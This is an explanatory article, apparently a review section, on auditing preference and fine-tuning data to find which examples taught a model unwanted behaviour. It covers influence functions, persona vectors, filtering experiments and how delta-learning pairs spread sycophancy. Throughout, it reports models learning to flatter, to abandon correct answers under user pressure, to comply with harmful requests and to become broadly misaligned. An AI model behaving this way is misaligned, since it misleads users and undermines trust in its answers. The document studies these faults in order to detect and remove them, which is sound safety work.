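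One block linked training pairs with bold headings to a change in the model's own formatting, and another involved longer replies to greetings. Both changes appeared in the trained model, which used about six times as much bold text and lengthened its replies to greetings from about 20 tokens to 34. A third block contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, along with training pairs whose winning responses complied. On OLMo 3, the method also identified harmful role-play requests, 39% of which the model complied with before DPO and 70% afterwards.

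According to the paper's abstract, the method "surfaced" the fault that depends on formatting instructions. But Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account by the same two researchers, explains that the block mixed prompts containing such instructions with general harmful requests, and doesn't claim that clustering alone would have identified the fault. Sampling also limits what clustering can find. If one pair in 1,000 teaches a behaviour, a random sample of 350 pairs has only a 30% chance of including even one of them, and the sampled prompts must also trigger the behaviour.

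### Influence functions and concept vectors

Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, estimate how the trained weights would change if one example counted slightly more. Let $f$ be something the auditor cares about, such as the model's error on a set of trusted labels. The influence of pair $d$ on $f$ is

$$I_f(d) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the training loss on the pair, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. $\nabla f$ shows which weight changes would raise $f$. The Hessian $H$ describes how the training loss curves, and its inverse accounts for the same push moving some weights much further than others. If $f$ is an error, a positive influence means that training on the pair increases it.

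Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped the labels on 4.17% of them to favour sycophantic responses, or on 6.56% to favour long ones. To find the flipped labels, they needed trusted pairs that showed the opposite preference. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and objective. Influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or several outlier-detection methods did.

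The trusted set largely determines what the method can find. A set of concise winning responses exposes labels that favour length, but it might not expose flattery. On the original data, with no flipped labels, people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. That is encouraging, but a random sample would also have contained many disputed labels, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons.

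The main obstacle is computation. In experiments by Min and colleagues, the gradient for one pair took up 160 megabytes, even though they trained only a small set of added weights. At that size, 15,000 gradients would take up 2.4 terabytes. They compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the total to under 4 gigabytes, and their version ran 2.5 times as fast as earlier methods.

Influence functions can also favour superficial similarity. If $f$ is the probability of one particular flattering answer, the top-ranked examples may share its vocabulary but not its flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces $f$ with the strength of a concept inside the model and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The concept's strength on an input is $v \cdot a$, where $v$ is a vector representing the concept and $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer.

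The vector can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a persona vector. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy or evil. They also offer a much faster way to score training data. For prompt $x$, training response $y$ and the model's own response $y'$, the score is

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

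The persona-vector score measures how much more of the trait the training response has than the response the model would have written itself. Xiao and Aranguri's pair vector is similar, but it uses the losing response instead of the model's own, so they don't have to generate anything for each pair. Kowal and colleagues show that the persona-vector score is a simplified form of Concept Influence that ignores the Hessian and uses activations in place of gradients. They also tried a "vector filter" that drops the model's own response and uses only $v^{\top}a(x,y)$.

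| Method | What it compares with the example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Weight changes that make given answers likelier | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Weight changes that strengthen a concept | 1,170 |
| Persona-vector difference | A trait direction, relative to the model's own response | 142 |
| Vector filter | A trait direction alone | 57 |

At these speeds, scoring a dataset as large as OLMo 2's would take about five days with influence functions and six hours with the vector filter. The influence function estimate excludes the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian.

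Kowal's team tested the methods on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on other subjects. Half the examples in each training set were bad and half were ordinary. Removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more reliably than removing those with the highest ordinary influence. The fast methods were competitive when the bad examples resembled the test questions. They did worse when the bad examples were faulty maths solutions, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely in that case.

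Influence functions and Concept Influence measure somewhat different things. Their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. An auditor who reads the top 50 examples from one method may therefore explain the behaviour differently from an auditor who uses the other.

The result was more modest on real data. Kowal and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset written by volunteers, raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest, the score was 0.8 and the model followed instructions as well as before. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how the methods would rank preference pairs.

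### When removing the top-ranked examples changes little

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee reported that removing the examples most associated with a behaviour usually did no more than removing random ones. They and their supervisors, Engels and Nanda, had expected it to work. They trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 supervised fine-tuning examples and examined seven behaviours that were more common afterwards:

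- using bold text and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of an issue;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning liberal on political questions;
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing potentially harmful requests and suggesting something else.

Probes, a judge model, activation comparisons and influence functions were used to rank the training examples for each behaviour. The top 10% or 25% were then removed, the model was retrained, and the result was compared with removing examples at random. Filtering clearly changed only refusal. Filtering with a probe also seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on the other behaviours too.

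The most surprising failure was the attempt to stop the model telling users that their feelings are valid. About 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contained the word "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples left the behaviour as common as before. The researchers also deleted all the bold markers from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

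Poor ranking methods don't seem to be the main explanation, because the same methods worked on a planted fault. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment in 18.7% of test responses. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Planted examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
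|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0% |

The activation-based method found slightly fewer of the planted examples than influence functions did, but removing the ones it found halved the remaining misbehaviour. Some planted examples must therefore matter more than others, so counting how many a method finds doesn't fully test it. The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers knew exactly how many examples to remove.

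Another experiment suggests why filtering failed on ordinary behaviours. Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, and all the behaviours except refusal still became more common, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent than after full training. A coding dataset contains few political questions or distressed users, so it probably did not teach those behaviours directly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned several versions of a typical AI assistant during earlier training, which included some conversations written by chatbots. They describe fine-tuning as eliciting the behaviours rather than teaching them, so training on almost any assistant data may bring out that whole character, including its politics.

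Refusal fits the other half of the explanation. It didn't increase with coding data, and it returned when the researchers added back the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal. Validating feelings fits neither half well. One test suggested that fine-tuning had taught it, yet filtering still failed. When the researchers started from an earlier version of the model with less exposure to assistant conversations, removing the top 10% of examples did reduce it somewhat.

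Rosser and Lee ran small experiments, using 1% of the original fine-tuning data and training only a set of added weights. Their model gave a usable assistant-style answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version, so some behaviours may have been too unstable to measure well. They also tested each behaviour with 100 questions, which could be too few to detect a modest effect.

Most importantly for RLHF, they didn't study preference data. A rare behaviour that appears in the winning responses but not the losing ones may be easier to trace in a preference dataset, as it was in OLMo 2.

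### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

A model can also pick up a fault from preference data that contains no clear example of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo 3 7B came to abandon correct answers under pressure. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in 11 ways, such as asking whether the model was sure. OLMo switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

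The preference data was Dolci, the same collection in which Bhalla and colleagues found flattery about pseudo-profound physics. Blank's team looked for pairs that might have taught the model to give in. Only 4% of the pairs contained a conversation with more than one exchange. Of these, 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in.

Claude Sonnet 5 also rated every pair for agreement with the user's stance. About 6% of winning responses agreed, as did a similar share of losing ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response won only 10.6% of the time. Judged by its labels, this dataset discourages agreement with users' mistakes.

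Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that wrote the responses. For about half of Dolci, Qwen3-32B wrote every winner and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every loser. This technique, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model's answers are better. The formula behind DPO shows what else it rewards. Suppose model $C$ writes every winner and model $R$ every loser. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from such a pair, the odds that $y_1$ is the winner are $p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)$ to $p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)$. The Bradley-Terry reward that reproduces those odds is

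$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

plus any amount that depends only on the prompt. The labels therefore reward whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, including habits that nobody wanted. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%, a ratio of about 22. Because the reward depends on the ratio, the new model can end up more sycophantic than either of the models that wrote its data. Training on the delta pairs alone brought the rate to 35% according to the main text, or 38% according to the appendix.

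This derivation covers only the kinds of responses in the data, which don't include reactions to an objection. It doesn't explain why a preference for one model's ordinary answers should carry over to its behaviour under pressure, but there is experimental evidence that it does. Blank's team trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers, and the log of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.76$).

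Larger models are often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the new models might have been imitating capable ones. The OLMo 2 models help separate these explanations because the 7-billion-parameter version was more sycophantic than the 32-billion-parameter version. Training on a preference for the smaller model's responses gave a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, while training on the opposite preference gave 11.9%. The difference is small, but the higher rate came from preferring the more sycophantic model rather than the more capable one.

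Reversing the labels in the Qwen pairs lowered sycophancy to 0.6%, but this result depends heavily on how the user objects. The table in the appendix separates objections that only question the answer from those that name a specific wrong answer.

| Model | Gives in when the user names no alternative | Gives in when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% |
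| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3, delta pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 before DPO | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO on new delta pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

OLMo 3 was already giving in almost every time the user named a wrong answer, so there was little room for an increase. For Tülu 3, the delta pairs raised sycophancy on one measure and lowered it on the other. Blank and colleagues say the wording doesn't affect their findings, but that seems too strong for Tülu 3. The wording may also help explain why Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only about 3 points in OLMo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers. Reversing the labels also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions to 39%, compared with 58% with the original labels.

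Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses, including KTO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses alone raised sycophancy to 21%, less than half the increase from DPO. This supports the idea that much of the effect comes from the difference between the two writers.

### Can a filter remove it?

Blank's team tried Xiao and Aranguri's method on this fault, but removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. Blank's team used a slightly different version, which measured the later model's responses with that model's own activations. Xiao and Aranguri had found this variant weaker, but the two versions of the vector were very similar, so the difference probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

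A more serious problem is that the test had little chance of showing an effect. Random samples of the delta pairs produced the following rates of sycophancy:

| Delta pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce nearly the full effect. Even if the filter had removed 60,000 delta pairs, about 65,000 would have remained, and a random sample of that size should still produce a rate of around 30%. The filter could have succeeded only if the remaining pairs carried much less of the signal than average. When many examples produce the same behaviour, removing some of them reveals little about which ones mattered.

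Training on the top-ranked pairs alone avoids this problem. Blank and colleagues did this using logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. It scores each pair by how much a chosen system prompt would raise the probability of the winner compared with the loser. Blank and colleagues used a prompt that tells the model to yield to social pressure. With OLMo's usual training settings, the top 25,000 pairs produced no more sycophancy than a random 25,000, although there was plenty of room for an increase. With more aggressive settings, the difference was under 3 points. The same method did select a more sycophantic subset from an older dataset, Tulu 2.5, so it can work when some pairs contain more of the signal than others.

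This is good evidence that no small group of delta pairs was responsible, but it depends on the score being accurate. Either all the pairs contribute about equally, or neither method measures what they contribute.

### Concentrated, spread out or already present

The results conflict less if faults can have different kinds of causes. In a limited number of OLMo 2's preference pairs, the preferred response openly complied with a harmful request, and those pairs looked different from the rest. The same was true of Rosser and Lee's financial advice and, to some extent, of refusal. Ranking and having a judge model read the data both work well on such faults.

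A two-dimensional example shows why a cause is harder to trace when it is spread over many training pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs each push the model 4 units towards a bad behaviour. Their total push is 4,000, and each pair gets a high score. Now suppose 200,000 pairs each push it 0.05 units towards the behaviour and 3 units towards better writing. Their total push towards the behaviour is larger, at 10,000, but each pair has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the behaviour, which ordinary variation between pairs would hide. Removing any 30,000 of these pairs would remove 15% of the push, whichever ones the developer chose.

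A behaviour that the model learned before fine-tuning depends even less on the fine-tuning data. If any examples of an assistant at work are enough to bring it out, the developer can't find the responsible examples by ranking them, and removing all the plausible candidates won't remove the behaviour. The developer would have to change the earlier training data or add examples that teach the opposite.

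A few extra training runs can help tell these cases apart. Training on random subsets of increasing size shows how much data it takes to produce the fault, and therefore how much a filter would have to remove before its failure to eliminate the fault meant anything. Training on only the top-ranked examples shows whether they have a stronger effect than others. Training on an unrelated part of the data, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems, shows whether the fault appears without any relevant examples. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than ranking.

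If the cause is spread across many examples, it can help to group them by source. Blank's team got a sycophancy rate of 21% from the half of Dolci whose responses came from a pool of 23 models, well below the rate from the delta pairs. They recommend choosing winners and losers from similarly sycophantic models, or from a large pool. Xiao and Aranguri also got their largest reduction by dropping whole source models. Both results suggest recording which model or person wrote each response, including the losing ones, which developers might otherwise discard.

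An auditor can also try to describe what a model would learn from a whole dataset without scoring the examples individually. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that best accounts for the preferences in a dataset. If a prompt telling the model to flatter people makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, a model trained on the data may learn flattery, even if every pair looks harmless. SALVE detected sycophancy and misalignment in subsets of Tulu 2.5 that the researchers had picked with logit-linear selection to carry those traits. Dolci would be a harder test, since logit-linear selection found no especially sycophantic subset in its delta pairs.

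The choice of prompt could greatly affect such a search. When Blank and colleagues told OLMo 3 to be extremely sycophantic and always agree with the user, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose by only 0.8 points. Telling it to change its answer when someone disagreed raised the rate by 16 points.
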